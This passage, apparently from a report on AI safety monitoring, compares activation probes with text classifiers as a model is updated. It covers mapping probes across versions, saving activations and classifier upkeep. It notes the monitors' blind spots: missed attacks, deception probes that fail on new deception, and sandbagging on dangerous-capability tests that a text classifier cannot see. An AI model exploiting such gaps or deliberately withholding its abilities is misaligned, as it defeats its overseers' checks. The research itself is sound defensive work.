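Retraining a probe often takes less compute than fitting a map. Sadeghi and Becker ran 16,000 texts through each model to fit and test their maps, while the Gemini probes needed 3,175 examples from one model. Using a map also loses some accuracy compared with training a new probe. A map has an advantage if the labelled data is no longer available, for instance because the operator had to delete private conversations it contained. It can also help someone with hundreds of probes, since the same map works for every probe on the same layer.

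The two approaches cost the same to run, because the operator can compute the mapped probe's weights once and discard the map.

Fitting a map requires activations from the old model, and that model may no longer be available when a problem appears. Before retiring a model, an operator can run a fixed set of texts through it and save the activations. Saving activations for one token from each of 16,000 texts, with 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each, takes about 131 megabytes per layer. The texts should include material close to what the monitor is meant to detect. Shared adapters like those Kim and colleagues fitted need similar paired data.

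A text classifier avoids these problems because it doesn't read the main model's activations. The same prompt gets the same score before and after the main model changes. Text classifiers are therefore more portable, but not necessarily more reliable. Flash-Lite, for example, missed 55% of long attacks. A classifier that checks replies also has to handle the new model's writing style.

Text classifiers also need upkeep, because most are language models, which their developers update and retire. Kramár and colleagues tried nine different instructions for their classifiers and found that the alternatives to the original mostly traded missed attacks for false alarms. When the classifier changes, its operating point may change too, so the operator has to measure it again.

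The main limitation of text classifiers is that they can't detect what the text doesn't show. A model that gives a wrong answer on a test of dangerous abilities may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be withholding the right answer, and its reply can be identical in both cases. A classifier given only that reply must score both cases the same. A probe could in principle distinguish them, although the deception probes tested so far often fail on new kinds of deception.

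A text classifier can also help to check a probe on requests whose wording is clearly harmful. The classifier's scores on a fixed set of prompts don't change when the main model does, so the operator can record how often the probe and classifier disagree on these prompts before and after the change. If disagreement rises from 2% to 10%, the probe's behaviour has changed. The operator can detect this without labelling any new prompts, whether the probe's scores have risen or fallen, but the comparison can't reveal a failure on prompts that the classifier also gets wrong.
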